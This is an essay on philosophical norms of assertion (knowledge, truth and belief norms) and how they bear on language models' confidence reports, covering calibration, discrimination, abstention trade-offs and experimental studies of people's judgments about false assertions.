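# Norms of assertion and AI confidence reports

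## Assertion, credence and the ways a machine reports confidence

A norm of assertion is a rule about what a speaker needs in order to state something properly. If someone at a bus stop announces that the last bus has gone, but has no idea whether it has, the people waiting may fairly complain. Philosophers disagree about what the speaker needed: knowledge that the bus had gone, belief that it had, good grounds for saying so, simply the truth of the claim, or readiness to answer for it. Much of the present debate starts from Timothy Williamson's *Knowing and asserting* (1996), in which he looked for the rules of assertion as one might look for the rules of a game.

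Large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, make some statements without qualification, hedge others with "probably" or "I think", and give a percentage with others. A confidence report is any output that conveys how sure the system is. It is an open question which norm, if any, such reports should meet.

### Content and force

People can promise, ask, warn and resign by speaking. Philosophers call these speech acts, and J. L. Austin founded the general theory of them in the mid-twentieth century. Assertion is the speech act that presents a proposition as true. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it can be true or false.

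A speaker performs a speech act by putting forward a content with a certain force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* explains that "The door is shut", "Is the door shut?" and "Shut the door!" have the same content, namely that the door is shut. They differ in force. A speaker uses the first to assert that content, the second to ask whether it is true, and the third to order someone to make it true.

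A person can say something true without asserting it. Somebody testing a microphone in a windowless room may say "It's raining" when it happens to be raining outside, without asserting that it is. A person who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" also utters the words "it is raining" without asserting them. Similarly, a language model may write "It was Station A" as a line of dialogue in a story, or as the translation of a sentence that the user typed in French. The sentence looks like telling somebody something only when the model gives it as the answer to a question.

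Defining assertion as presenting something as true is useful but incomplete. Peter Pagin and Neri Marsili point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* that guesses and conjectures also present their contents as true in some sense, so the definition doesn't separate "It was Station A" from "My guess is Station A". One popular view is that the flat statement is subject to a requirement that doesn't apply to the guess, and the search for a norm of assertion is the attempt to identify that requirement.

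### "Assert p only if C"

Williamson gave the search its standard form. The rule reads "One must: assert p only if p has C", where p stands for any proposition and C for a property still to be named. Each of the main positions fills in C differently:

- the knowledge norm: assert p only if you know p;
- the truth norm: assert p only if p is true;
- the justification norm: assert p only if you have good enough grounds for believing p;
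- the belief norm: assert p only if you believe p.

The knowledge and truth norms are factive, meaning that no false assertion can satisfy them. The truth norm does not fit a ranking from lenient to strict, such as the rough one from belief up to certainty in Gerken and Petersen's *Epistemic norms of assertion and action*. It is stricter than a demand for good grounds in that it rules out well-supported falsehoods, but laxer in that it allows lucky guesses.

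The schema gives a condition that a speaker must meet to be permitted to assert something, but meeting C need not make the assertion proper all things considered. Someone who reveals a friend's secret may do wrong even if they know that what they say is true. Lying to save a life may be right, although it breaks most of the candidate rules. The debate concerns only the speaker's standing with respect to the proposition, so judging cases requires setting aside tact, law and morality, which is hard to do.

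Williamson also called his rule constitutive, which has caused a good deal of confusion. The usual contrast between regulative and constitutive rules comes from John Searle. A regulative rule governs an activity that exists without it. People would eat without a rule against chewing with an open mouth, and someone who breaks that rule is still eating. A constitutive rule defines the activity. Nobody can break the rule for checkmate, for example, because a position that does not meet it is not checkmate. Williamson's rule fits neither category neatly. He held that it is essential to assertion, but also that someone who breaks it has still made an assertion. He surely had to accept the second claim, because otherwise his knowledge norm would make it impossible to assert something one did not know.

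Marsili (2019), in *The norm of assertion*, clarifies this by distinguishing two rules that others had treated as one. The first is a command to assert p only if p has C, which speakers can and do break. The second, which nobody can break, defines asserting p as saying p while being subject to that command. A liar disobeys the command but is still subject to it, and so still asserts. Marsili concludes that the command itself is not constitutive in any sense useful to the debate. Other critics doubt the comparison with games altogether. Chess players settle disputes about the rules by checking the rule book, whereas philosophers of assertion appeal to intuitions about odd sentences. Pagin has pressed this contrast, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* sets it out at length.

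If being subject to the norm of assertion is part of what asserting is, a machine that has no obligations asserts nothing, however fluent its sentences are. If the norm only regulates assertion, we can first recognise a machine's output as an assertion and then ask what rule it should meet.

### Breaking a rule without blame

Suppose a friend asks whether you have any pets, and you reply that you have a cat at home. You have had the cat for years but, unknown to you, thieves took it an hour ago. Your reply was false, so it broke any factive norm, yet it seems exactly the right thing to have said.

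Defenders of factive norms answer that you broke the rule but have an excellent excuse. Keith DeRose says an assertion has primary propriety if it meets the rule, and secondary propriety if the speaker reasonably thinks it does. The remark about the cat has only secondary propriety. Critics such as Jennifer Lackey find the distinction spurious. They say that if reasonably thinking you meet the rule entitles you to speak, then the norm should have required only that reasonable belief.

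Some experiments have tested whether people can tell an excused breach of a rule from no breach. In *Excuse Validation*, Turri and Blouw gave 153 participants one of five short stories. In one, a driver watches her speedometer, which reads 55 miles per hour in a 55 zone, but it is faulty and she is doing 60. Participants first had to confirm her real speed and the limit. Across the five stories, 92% said that the protagonist deserved no criticism, but only about half agreed that the conduct was in any sense incorrect. Responses to a story about a false assertion were much the same as those to the driving story. In a second experiment, 56% said that the protagonist broke the rules. When Turri and Blouw removed the detailed excuse from a story about a chess player who overran his time, 93 of 95 participants said that he had broken the rules.

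So people tend to deny that someone plainly broke a rule when they do not want to blame anyone. This weakens a common argument against factive norms, that the cat owner broke no rule because nobody would blame them, but it does not establish such a norm. It also makes intuitions about proper assertion somewhat harder to rely on, since it is not obvious whether they concern following the rule or deserving blame.

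Doreen's speedometer also illustrates a distinction that Gerken and Petersen take from Davide Fassio, between satisfying a norm and regulating one's conduct by it. Drivers satisfy the speed limit by not exceeding it, and regulate their driving by checking the speedometer. Similarly, a speaker who wants to say only true things must rely on evidence and confidence, because no one can check the truth directly. A language model answering from memory, without a search engine, can rely only on whatever internal signs of reliability its training has left it.

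### Credence and calibration

Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1, a credence. In *The relationship between belief and credence* (2020), Jackson says she believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, but her credence is about 0.9999 in the first and about 0.9 in the second. Belief is coarser than credence, with three options (believe, disbelieve, or withhold judgment), and philosophers dispute how the two are related. On the threshold view, believing a proposition is nothing more than having a credence in it above a certain level. It is hard to set that level without being arbitrary, and some philosophers let it vary with the context or the stakes. A speaker with a credence of 0.7 believes the proposition if the threshold is 0.6 but not if it is 0.9.

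A confidence report can be judged by two standards. It meets a belief-relative standard if it matches the speaker's own credence, and a world-relative standard if it matches the facts, or the frequency with which the speaker is right. A forecaster who is 0.9 confident of rain and says "90%" meets the belief-relative standard whether or not it rains. If it rains on only half of the days for which she says "90%", she fails the world-relative standard, even if every report was sincere.

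Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, draw this distinction for language models. Eliminating factual errors would require a model's output to match the external world. They propose a complementary goal, faithful uncertainty, in which the confidence of each answer's wording matches the model's internal state. They think this goal is more attainable because everything needed to meet it is already inside the model. Measuring that match is a separate problem. The argument is reasonable, but a listener who wants to know which channel showed a programme may care little about the model's internal state.

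The most widely used world-relative standard is calibration. A speaker is well calibrated if 70% of the claims they make with confidence 0.7 are correct, and similarly for every other level. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. It is also surprisingly easy to achieve. Yona and colleagues imagine a system that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to everything it says and is right 60% of the time. The system is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. It lacks discrimination, the capacity to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones.

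When a model discriminates poorly between its right and wrong answers, reducing errors by declining to answer also means withholding many right answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a well-calibrated model gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut that to 5% by declining to answer when confidence is low, it has to withhold 52% of the answers it would have got right.

Researchers often estimate a language model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and measuring how consistent its answers are. The answers can differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. The resulting estimate is called intrinsic confidence, meaning the confidence that an observer attributes to the model from its own behaviour. Researchers measure consistency in different ways. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) defines a model's confidence in a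 claim as the rate at which its other sampled answers do not contradict that claim. Under this definition, an answer of "I'm not sure" does not count against the claim, but it would if researchers counted only the answers that repeat the claim.

The consistency of a model's answers is evidence about their accuracy. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), base models are "remarkably calibrated" when one measures confidence by sampling whole answers and comparing their meanings. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that this further training makes models more overconfident.

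### One question, six replies

Benchmarks of obscure facts contain questions such as which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. Suppose researchers put a similar question to a model 100 times, and it answers "Station A" 70 times and names other stations in the remaining 30 runs. Suppose also that, across all the questions on which the model gives the same answer about 70% of the time, that answer is right 55% of the time. The model is therefore overconfident in this range, because if it said "70%" on a thousand such questions, it would be right on only about 550 of them.

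A language model can convey confidence in several ways. It can make a flat statement, which sounds fully confident whether or not the model's internal confidence is high. It can also hedge with a word that weakens its commitment, give a number, or abstain. The software around the model may also display a separate confidence score beside the answer, so that any doubt appears in the score and not in the sentence. One reply can mix these forms. *MetaFaith* (2025) gives the example "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which states his nationality and occupation flatly but hedges his birth year.

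For the television question, six replies in words are worth comparing:

- "It was A." This is the flat statement.
- "Probably A." A speaker who drops from a flat claim to "probably" under challenge normally counts as retreating, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* observes.
- "I am 70% confident it was A." The wording is about the speaker, and the figure comes from the model's agreement with itself.
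- "There is a 55% chance it was A." The wording is about the station. The figure comes from a record of past answers, which somebody had to mark, and the model may have no access to it.
- "My guess is A." This names the same station while disclaiming the authority of a statement.
- "I don't know." People give this reply quite naturally to a question that was about television and not about their knowledge. Here it would also keep back an answer that is more likely right than wrong.

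The two numerical replies meet different standards. "I am 70% confident" matches the model's state, as far as anyone can read it, but overstates its record. "There is a 55% chance" matches the record but not the state. If the series did start on Station A, the unqualified "It was A" is true, but it sounds much more certain than 70 runs in 100 would warrant.

The 70% is only a stand-in for a credence. It measures what the model does over repeated runs, and whether any credence underlies that behavior is disputed. If we treat the model for now as a speaker with a credence of 0.7 and a record of 55%, the theories of assertion disagree about which of the six replies it may give.

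## The view that speakers must know, or at least be right

Under Williamson's norm, a model may say "It was A" only if it knows that the series started on Station A. Being right is not enough, and neither is being very confident. This is a strict rule for something as common as assertion, but much ordinary conversation fits it.

### The case for knowledge

Suppose a lottery company has drawn the winner from a million tickets but has not yet announced it. Elliot, with no inside information, tells Stanley, "Your ticket didn't win." *Stick to the Facts* (Whiting, 2013) uses this example to present one of Williamson's arguments. Elliot is almost certainly right, yet many people feel he should not have said it without qualification. If assertion required only a high probability, his remark would be acceptable. The knowledge norm explains why it isn't, provided that nobody can know from the odds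 alone that a ticket lost.

Williamson also used the lottery case against the truth norm. If one must not say false things, then one should not speak without evidence, just as a rule against burying the living means that one should not bury anybody without evidence that they are dead. But Elliot has excellent evidence, so the truth norm seems to let him speak even with this added requirement.

Some lottery assertions sound acceptable. If Stanley announces that he is quitting his job because he must have won, a friend may well reply, "Don't be silly, your ticket didn't win." Defenders of the knowledge norm can answer that Stanley could still object, "You don't know that!", or that the stakes are high enough to justify overriding the norm. The second answer seems too easy, since it could be used to defend almost any norm against almost any counterexample.

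People also challenge assertions by asking about knowledge. "How do you know?" is a fair response to nearly any flat statement, and the speaker can't reasonably reply that they never claimed to know. On Williamson's view, this question implicitly challenges the speaker's authority to make the statement. The more aggressive "Do you know that?" challenges it openly, and the still more aggressive "You don't know that!" denies it. Requests for information follow the same pattern. "Do you know what time it is?" works just as well as "What time is it?", and someone who can't help says "I don't know" even when the question was only about the time. The knowledge norm also explains why it is absurd to say "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do", since nobody could know both halves.

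Igor Douven, who thinks that good grounds are enough, explains the challenges differently, and Reuter and Brössel endorse his explanation in *No Knowledge Required* (2018). On his account, people who have good reasons for a belief typically know it to be true, so "How do you know?" is just the usual way to ask for reasons. This is plausible for that question but less convincing for "You don't know that!", which Stanley could say to Elliot while accepting everything Elliot says about the odds.

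### Truth without knowledge

Matthew Weiner defended the truth norm in 2005, partly by pointing to predictions. An old sailor who says "It'll rain before dark" seems to speak properly without knowing that it will. Weiner explained the lottery case with general rules of conversation. Stanley already knows the odds, so Elliot's remark would be pointless unless Elliot had inside information. Elliot therefore misleads Stanley by suggesting that he has some.

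Whiting shares Weiner's conclusion but rejects this argument for it. Speakers can normally cancel what they merely suggest. Someone who praises a student's handwriting in a reference can add that they don't mean to imply that the student is bad at philosophy. But if Elliot adds that he has no inside information, his remark still sounds wrong. Whiting also imagines a case in which Elliot does have inside information, because he knows that the balls are weighted against Stanley's ticket. The suggestion is then true, but he still shouldn't say flatly that the ticket lost.

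Whiting's own defence separates the existence of a warrant, or permission, from a person's having it. If snow makes it reasonable for Harry to stay indoors, the warrant exists whether or not he has looked outside, but he can't stay in because of the snow unless he knows about it. On the truth norm, if the ticket lost, that fact was a warrant for Elliot's statement, but Elliot did not have the warrant. Someone who asks "How do you know?" is asking whether the speaker has the warrant. So the truth norm can explain the same conversations as the knowledge norm.

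Whiting also uses the distinction to argue against the knowledge norm. If knowing that the bank is closed is what permits David to say so, he must know that he knows it in order to act on that permission. We would then expect people to sometimes ask, "Do you know that you know that?", but they hardly ever do. The argument depends on Whiting's assumption that the only reasons people can act on are facts they know, which several leading defenders of the knowledge norm also accept.

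A weakness of Whiting's view is that it permits someone to say "It was A" on a whim, as long as they happen to be right. Whiting can add that the guesser did not have the warrant, and that we often judge people by whether they had it. But then people who apply his norm would criticise almost the same speakers as people who apply Williamson's, and would differ mainly in how they describe the fault.

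Jason Stanley proposed a stricter requirement in 2008, that a speaker must be certain. "Dogs bark, but I'm not certain that they do" sounds about as bad as the version with "know". The obvious objection is that hardly anyone is certain of most of what they say. Vollet (2022), in *Certainty and Assertion*, answers that what counts as certain depends on the context. He means epistemic certainty, which depends on the speaker's evidence and not on how sure they feel. On such a view, a chatbot might need much less evidence to name a television station than to state a dose of medicine. However, one piece of conversational evidence favours knowledge over certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "Do you know if it's raining?" is a normal way to open a conversation about the weather, but "Are you certain that it's raining?" is not.

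### Unlucky falsehoods and lucky truths

Under both the knowledge norm and the truth norm, the cat owner, who spoke falsely without knowing it, broke a rule and needs an excuse. Speakers who are right by luck are a further problem for the knowledge norm. Suppose a friend on the phone asks June the time. She reads 5.30 from a station clock and says it is 5.30. The clock stopped weeks ago, but her answer happens to be right. Philosophers call such stories Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper, and most of them deny that June knows the time. The truth norm permits her answer, but the knowledge norm implies that she too broke a rule and needs an excuse. That is harder to accept, because she gave her friend the correct time.

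The philosopher John Turri has defended the knowledge norm with a long series of experiments. In *Objections and Replies*, a chapter of his 2016 book on the subject, he argues that some of these speakers do know. In one story, a driver sees a barn, unaware that it is the only real one in an area that a film crew has filled with fake barn fronts. Philosophers tend to say she doesn't know it is a barn, but an overwhelming majority of Turri's participants said she did know and should say so. When the speaker's evidence had nothing to do with why the claim was true, as with June's clock, participants disagreed more, but most who denied that the speaker knew also denied that the speaker should make the claim.

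Turri has a further argument for the excuse reply. A contestant in a natural baking contest uses artificial sweetener from a packet that the factory mislabelled "natural sugar". As in the experiments with Blouw, about half of participants denied that she broke the rules, but almost everyone agreed when Turri asked whether she "unintentionally" broke them. He found the same pattern when he asked whether a coin collector who had been cheated made a false statement, or unintentionally made one. This is weaker evidence about assertion than about blame, because Turri asked whether the collector's statement was false, not whether it broke a rule. Someone who thinks that good grounds are enough for assertion can agree that the collector unintentionally said something false.

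### What people say about false assertions

In *The test of truth* (2013), Turri gave participants a story about Maria, who owns so many watches that she keeps an inventory. A guest asks whether she has a certain Rolex, and the inventory says that she does. In one version the inventory is right, and in the other it contains a rare mistake. When it was right, only 3% of participants said that Maria should not tell her guest she has the watch. When it was wrong, 80% did, although her evidence was the same. To check whether people were worried about the consequences of a mistake, Turri then varied who was asking. Of 105 new participants, 71% objected to the false claim when a neighbour asked out of curiosity, 65% when an insurance appraiser asked and 74% when a federal prosecutor did. In *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion* (2015), Turri tested knowledge directly. In one story someone asks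 Mallory whether avocados contain vitamin K, and participants mostly agreed that he should say they do if he knew it, but not if he didn't.

In one of the Maria experiments, 116 people chose what she should say from seven answers, ranging from "I definitely do have one" to "I definitely don't have one". When the inventory was wrong, the most common choice was "I probably do have one", which Turri counts in favour of a factive norm. But a surprising number thought Maria should deny having the watch, against her own evidence. That denial would violate the knowledge norm, because she doesn't know the watch is missing. These participants seem to have considered what it would be best to say given all the facts, including those Maria didn't have.

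Reuter and Brössel make a similar criticism of the word "should". If a child leaves a toy in one box and someone moves it to another while she is out of the room, in one sense she shouldn't look in the first box, because she won't find the toy there. But she breaks no rule by looking. Reuter and Brössel would ask instead whether Maria is permitted to make the claim. They also suspected that a sentence saying the inventory wasn't perfect might make Maria seem less justified. When they removed it, they reported, most participants said that she should make the false claim.

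In *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* (2021), Turri replied that they had also changed other things, such as describing the inventory as malfunctioning. He ran his original story with and without the disputed sentence on 210 people, and the sentence made no difference. In a second experiment, he asked whether Maria's evidence justified her in saying that she had the watch. With simple answer options, 98% said it did when the watch was there, but only 40% when it wasn't. So people's judgments of justification may also depend on truth, which makes it harder to explain the results by justification instead.

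The largest body of contrary evidence comes from Markus Kneer. In *The norm of assertion: Empirical data* (2018), 337 participants read about June, who sees a stopped clock showing 5.30. In one version the time was actually 4.18. In another the clock happened to be right, and only 38% said that June knew the time, but 95% said that she should tell her friend it was 5.30. A second experiment, with 350 participants, concerned Bob, who thinks his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. In the false version she now has a Mercedes. *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (2021) tested the car story on 461 native speakers across the three countries, after exclusions. In a separate story, a man at an airport tells a woman her gate number. Between 96% and 99% in each country approved if he had read it on the departures list, but at most 12%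 approved if he had only a hunch. Kneer concludes that people expect speakers to have good reasons but not necessarily to be right.

Turri, in *Revisiting Norms of Assertion* (2018), found a flaw in Kneer's first set of studies. Kneer asked for a plain yes or no on whether Bob should make the claim, but for knowledge he offered a choice between "really knows" and "merely believes". People credit others with knowledge less readily when offered that contrast, so the gap Kneer found between the two judgments could be partly an effect of wording. Turri repeated the car story with matching options and 185 participants. In the version where the claim was false, 60% said that Bob knew the car was American when the options were "knows" and "doesn't know", but only 2% did when they were "actually knows" and "only thinks he knows". Answers about what Bob should say changed in the same way.

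| Story and study | Question about the false claim | Share approving |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's watch, Turri 2013 | Should she tell her guest? | about 20% |
| Maria's watch, Turri 2021 | Should she tell her guest? | 19% |
| June's clock, Kneer 2018 | Should she say it? | 65% |
| June's clock, Kneer 2018 | Is it permitted or appropriate? | 85% |
| Jill's car, Kneer 2018 | Should he say it? | 65% |
| Jill's car, Kneer 2018 | Is it appropriate? | 90% |
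| Jill's car, Kneer 2021 | Should he say it? | US 80%, Germany 75%, Japan 83% |
| Jill's car, Turri 2018 | "Should" or "should not" | 93% |
| Jill's car, Turri 2018 | "Actually should" or "only thinks he should" | 22% |

The flaw is real, but it doesn't refute Kneer's case. Turri counted only participants who correctly answered that Jill does not drive an American car, and with plain options 93% of them still thought that Bob should say she does. The options also can't explain why about 20% approved of Maria's false claim and 93% of Bob's, since both questions offered a plain choice. The stories differ in other ways. For example, the car story says outright that Bob isn't aware of the change, which may lead readers to judge from his point of view.

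People probably use two standards, one for what it would be best to say given the facts and one for what a speaker can fairly say given their evidence. Small changes of wording probably move them from one to the other. Turri now claims only a strong general tendency to link assertion with knowledge. He rejects a rule without exceptions, so even on his reading the experiments do not support a norm as strict as Williamson's.

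### Holding AI to the truth

For the television question, the knowledge norm rules out a flat "It was A", because a model that is right on only 55% of such questions would be lucky to be right on this one. The truth norm permits that answer if the series did start on Station A. Both norms allow "I don't know".

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, was an early proposal that AI systems should avoid stating falsehoods. It distinguished truthfulness in this sense from honesty, which is saying what one believes. An assessor can check truthfulness by comparing statements with the world, without first working out what the system believes, if it believes anything. The proposed standard was to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are roughly statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. Evans and colleagues expected the standard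 to rise over time, with institutions to test systems before and after release. A mistake that no feasible system would have caught does not count against the system, so the negligence condition partly serves the same purpose as excuses in the human debate.

A regulator might want to go further and demand almost no false statements. A model can always comply by saying nothing, so what matters is how many answers it would have to withhold. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, reducing errors to 5% of all questions meant withholding 52% of the right answers. Per thousand questions, the model starts with 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones, and ends with about 360 right, 50 wrong and 590 withheld. About 12% of the 410 or so answers it still gives are false, so it would break the truth norm roughly once in every eight statements even after withholding most of its answers.

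Yona and colleagues simulated a model that was almost perfectly calibrated. They generated 25,000 answers, drew the confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, and adjusted the scores to match the actual success rates. This adjustment changes the scores but does not move wrong answers below right ones, and only the order of the answers by confidence matters when a model withholds its least confident ones.

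Two imaginary models show the difference. Both answer 750 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first gives every answer a confidence of 0.75, like the system that attached 0.6 to everything. Its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones, so to get down to 50 errors it must withhold four fifths of its answers at random, including 600 right ones. The second gives 750 of its answers a confidence of 0.96, and 720 of those are right. It gives the other 250 a confidence of 0.12, and 30 of those are right. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but only the second has discrimination, so it can get down to 30 errors by withholding the low-confidence group, which loses only 30 right answers.

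Researchers often measure discrimination by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The simulated model scored 0.71. With the same cut in errors, a model scoring 0.85 would still lose about 28% of its right answers, and the loss falls below 5% only at scores of about 0.95 or more. The published results that Yona and colleagues reviewed, some of them for older models such as GPT-4, mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They conjecture that models answering from memory may never separate truths from errors perfectly. Models can also make fewer errors by learning more facts, and Yona and colleagues think this explains most of the progress on such questions.

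### Following a rule one cannot check

A model's wrong answer about one station may come with the same internal signs as its right answer about another. The model then can't detect which answer breaks the truth norm, so one may doubt that a norm like this can guide it at all. Whiting would reply that a norm states the standard an act must meet, not how to tell whether the act meets it, just as a speed limit applies even to drivers with faulty speedometers.

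This seems right, but a model answering from memory must still regulate itself by its internal signs, most likely by withholding answers below some confidence threshold. The truth norm does not determine where that threshold should be. It limits when speakers may assert something but never requires them to, so a silent model satisfies it completely, and the hundreds of right answers it withholds do not count against it. Whoever sets the threshold needs some other basis for valuing those answers.

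The knowledge norm is even harder for a model to follow. Whiting objected that it would require speakers to know that they know, which seems excessive for David and the bank. For a language model the difficulty is practical, because even if it has learned which station showed the series, it may have no way to tell that answer from one it has made up.

Developers can check a model's statements against an answer key, see which were false, and change the training accordingly. So a factive norm can guide the people who build and test a system even when the system can't apply it to an individual answer.

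## The view that speakers must believe what they say

The belief norm requires only that speakers believe what they assert. Speakers can usually tell whether they meet this requirement, though they often can't tell whether what they say is true. Someone who says they have a cat at home, unaware that thieves have just taken it, satisfies the norm and needs no excuse. A liar breaks it, even if what they say happens to be true.

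### Sincerity

Kent Bach thinks the only rule of assertion is that speakers must believe what they say. On his account, to assert something is to express a belief in it, and people who express beliefs they don't have are insincere. In *Deriving the Norm of Assertion*, Ball quotes Bach's explanation of why knowledge still seems to matter. Bach holds that belief has its own norm, which is to believe only what you know. Anyone who follows both rules will assert only what they know, so assertion doesn't need a separate knowledge norm.

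Frank Hindriks had made a similar argument in 2007. Where people have normal trust in each other, they ought to be sincere, so they ought to assert only what they believe. They also ought to believe only what they know, so Hindriks concluded that they ought to assert only what they know. Ball objects that "ought" changes its meaning between the two premises. The duty to be sincere is moral and concerns how people treat each other, whereas the duty to believe only what you know is epistemic and concerns how you manage your own beliefs. A man who carelessly forms a belief about a train time and sincerely passes it on has broken the epistemic duty, but the argument doesn't show that he has wronged his listener.

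As a repair, Ball suggests that people who assert something may also express an intention that their listener believe it. If listeners can know what they are told only when the speaker knows it, then an ignorant speaker is inviting them to believe something they won't know, which one morally ought not to do. This argument is more convincing, but it relies on a duty to protect other people's beliefs, which doesn't follow from sincerity alone.

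How much the belief norm demands depends on the standard for belief. *A Defense of Knowledge Norm Parity* (Lauffer, 2024) argues that people should believe and assert only what they know. One difficulty with this view is that people add "I believe" to a claim to show that they are less than sure, which would be odd if they thought they should believe only what they know.

### Claire's 500 tickets

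In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) accept a belief norm but argue that belief requires very little. They start from work by John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre on how people use the word "think". Suppose Liam's friend John is bringing takeaway for dinner, and Liam gives Indian a 55% chance, Chinese 25%, Thai 15% and Italian 5%. If someone asks Liam what he thinks John will bring, he can perfectly well answer, "I think he'll bring Indian."

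Their most extreme case is an office lottery with 2,000 tickets. Claire has bought 500, and 1,500 colleagues have bought one each. Claire will probably lose, since her chance of winning is 25%, but she is 500 times as likely to win as anyone else. If someone asks who you think will win, you needn't name anyone, but "I think Claire will win" sounds natural. So it seems you can reasonably believe something with a credence of only 0.25.

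Hawthorne and his co-authors thought that assertion was more demanding than this. Mandelkern and Dorst disagree. If Lucy asks who is going to win, they think Jill can properly reply, "It'll be Claire. She bought 500 tickets!" They claim that one may assert something without knowing it, without being sure of it, and with a credence below 1, far below 1, or even below 0.5. Readers who reject the last claim can still accept Liam's flat "He'll bring Indian", since his credence is 0.55. There are other cases like Claire's, where the chance is below one half. A host may well announce that 98 guests are coming because 98 have accepted, but if each guest independently has a 1% chance of not turning up, the chance that all 98 come is only 37%.

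They propose a norm of saying the strongest thing you believe about the question under discussion. They borrow Ben Holguín's idea that your belief about a question is your best guess at its answer, where a good guess is both informative and likely to be true. "Somebody will win" is certain to be true, but it is a poor guess because it gives Lucy no information about who will win.

On this view, belief depends on the question, which has a strange consequence. If Lucy asks "Will Claire win, yes or no?", the best guess is presumably no, since Claire has a 75% chance of losing. Jill could answer "It'll be Claire" to one question and "No" to the other without any change in her credences.

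The knowledge norm gives almost the reverse verdicts. Miriam has one of the 2,000 lottery tickets and tells Lucy that she is relying on winning instead of saving for retirement. Lucy says, "You're not going to win the lottery!" Her claim is 99.95% likely to be true, but it breaks the knowledge norm on the usual view that nobody can know this from the odds alone. Mandelkern and Dorst permit both Lucy's claim and Jill's, which is 25% likely to be true.

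### What ordinary conversation shows

Defenders of strong assertion think that an unhedged statement conveys much more than a best guess. Van Elswyk holds in *Hedging in discourse* that such a statement signals by default that the speaker knows it is true, and that a hedge replaces this signal with a weaker one. In *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, Benton agrees about the signal and explains it by a norm that speakers must know what they assert. But a statement could signal knowledge even if no norm required the speaker to have it.

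Mandelkern and Dorst point out that people make weakly supported statements all the time. A racegoer says "Slippery Pete's gonna win this one", and nobody objects. Defenders of strong assertion can call this an excused breach, as when people in a queue let an elderly person go first although the rule is to wait your turn. Mandelkern and Dorst concede that this reply makes the norm harder to refute with examples, so they look for other evidence. But the case for the knowledge norm also rests on what people ordinarily say, and they reasonably complain that its defenders can't count only the conversations that support it. Examples like the racegoer's favour the weak view, because nobody at the races seems to be excusing the racegoer.

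The racegoer may only be predicting or guessing, rather than asserting. Mandelkern and Dorst accept that all their examples are "sayings", but they want a way to pick out the assertions that doesn't already assume a strong norm. Some of their examples are also about the past, as when people argue about who won an election after the polls close but before anyone has counted the votes. Still, some of the examples look like guesses. A quiz contestant admits that he doesn't know when the Seven Years' War started, the host tells him to guess, and he says, "The war started in 1760". Defenders of strong assertion report that everyone they asked preferred "My guess is that the war started in 1760". Their poll was informal, but it suggests that the flat version is a little out of place even in a quiz.

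The way people ask for information also seems to favour the weak view. "What do you think will happen in the race?" is a normal way to get an answer such as "Joe will win", even from Marta, who follows politics closely but can't know the result. "What are you certain of about the election?" would probably get only dull replies, such as that it will take place. Marta's answer doesn't seem to be short for "I think Joe will win". If it were, "Joe will win" should also work as short for "Mark thinks Joe will win" when someone asks what Mark thinks will happen, but it is a strange reply to that question.

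Defenders of strong assertion answer that people may give a stronger reply than the question called for. They compare this to German questions that indicate what kind of evidence the answer should rest on, which a speaker may answer using better evidence. This explains why someone who knows the result can reply "Joe won" when asked what they think, but not why Marta can reply flatly when everyone is aware that she doesn't know. But Benton has his own evidence from questions, since people who would usually ask "Do you know?" switch to "Do you have any idea?" when a guess will do.

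Mandelkern and Dorst also argue from how people report what others have said. If Liam says on the phone that John will bring Indian food, Mark can report that Liam thinks so, but it would be odd to report, on that basis alone, that Liam is certain or takes himself to know. The reply is that "thinks" doesn't mean "merely thinks". Journalists often write that experts think something without implying that the experts don't know it. That is true, so the first report is compatible with either view. But if flat statements convey knowledge, Mark should also be able to report that Liam takes himself to know, and the reply does less to explain why that sounds wrong.

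Challenges and hedges favour the strong view. The aggressiveness of "You don't know that!" is puzzling if the speaker only needed to believe the claim. Mandelkern and Dorst reply that "Do you think that?" is odder still, because it suggests that the speaker may have broken the most basic rule. They also describe a conversation in which Liam says that he doesn't know what John will bring, Mark asks what he thinks, and Liam answers "He'll get Indian". It would be absurd for Mark to then ask how he knows. Defenders of strong assertion reply that Mark himself lowered the standard, just as a teacher who encourages students to guess can't then fairly demand proof.

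If flat statements only conveyed belief, adding "I think" should make little difference, but "Amia went home early, I think" is clearly weaker than "Amia went home early". Benton also notes that it is odd to say "Perhaps Amia went home early; indeed, I know this", apparently because a speaker who knows has no reason to hedge. Mandelkern and Dorst argue instead that "I think" weakens the statement by suggesting that the speaker couldn't say "I know", whereas the flat sentence leaves this open. Their opponents ask why the flat sentence doesn't suggest the same thing if it doesn't convey knowledge, since its speaker could also have said "I know" but didn't.

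Benton borrows a subtler argument from Jonathan Adler. In a murder game, one player says that either Miss Scarlett did it or the weapon was a wrench. Another replies that the wrench was too heavy for Miss Scarlett. If each half of the first claim independently had a 50% chance of being true, the whole claim would have a 75% chance, and the reply would lower it to about 67%. Yet the players treat the reply as a useful addition rather than an objection, as if they already knew the first claim to be true. This argument is less persuasive than the evidence from hedges, because people rarely work out such probabilities in conversation.

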